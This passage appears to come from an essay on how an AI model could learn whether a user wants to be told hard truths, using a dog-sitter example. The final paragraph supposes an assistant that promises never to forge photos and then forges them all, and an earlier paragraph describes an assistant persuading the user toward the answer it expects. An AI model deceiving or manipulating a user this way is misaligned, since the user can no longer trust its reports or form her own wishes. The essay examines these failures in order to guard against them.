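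A general question does less harm than a specific offer. When she first sets up the assistant, it could ask whether she ever wants it to keep bad news from her, or to tell her something untrue to spare her feelings. She may well answer the two differently. The parents who had their embryos tested for the Huntington's gene wanted the clinic to keep a fact from them, which it could do without telling them anything false.

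Her answer may depend on how the assistant asks. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's statements about their own values change even with the order of the questions. In another study they cite, people disagreed about the rational choice in a gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds after the researchers argued for one answer. An assistant that argues well could persuade her to give the answer it expects. It would be safer to ask in several ways, at different times and without arguing, and to do nothing drastic if her answers conflict.

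Her answer may also rest on a false belief. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a system should do for someone who wants to smoke only because he thinks it's harmless. The dog owner might insist on a sitter who sends photos because she thinks photos prove that the dog has been out. Telling her that they don't is a good first step, because she can then choose again with more accurate information. It also creates a separating case if she now has to choose between a sitter who reliably walks the dog and one who reliably sends photos.

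Suppose she says, "No, never forge anything." Most people would probably say this, and it gives an assistant that would otherwise have forged photos good evidence against doing so. But someone who only wanted comfort now would say it too, as the father would if asked about a forged insurance certificate. An assistant that concluded she only wanted comfort could promise never to forge a photo, which would comfort her, and then forge them all. To prevent that, its designers have to decide in advance that it will treat her "no" as a wish about the dog.
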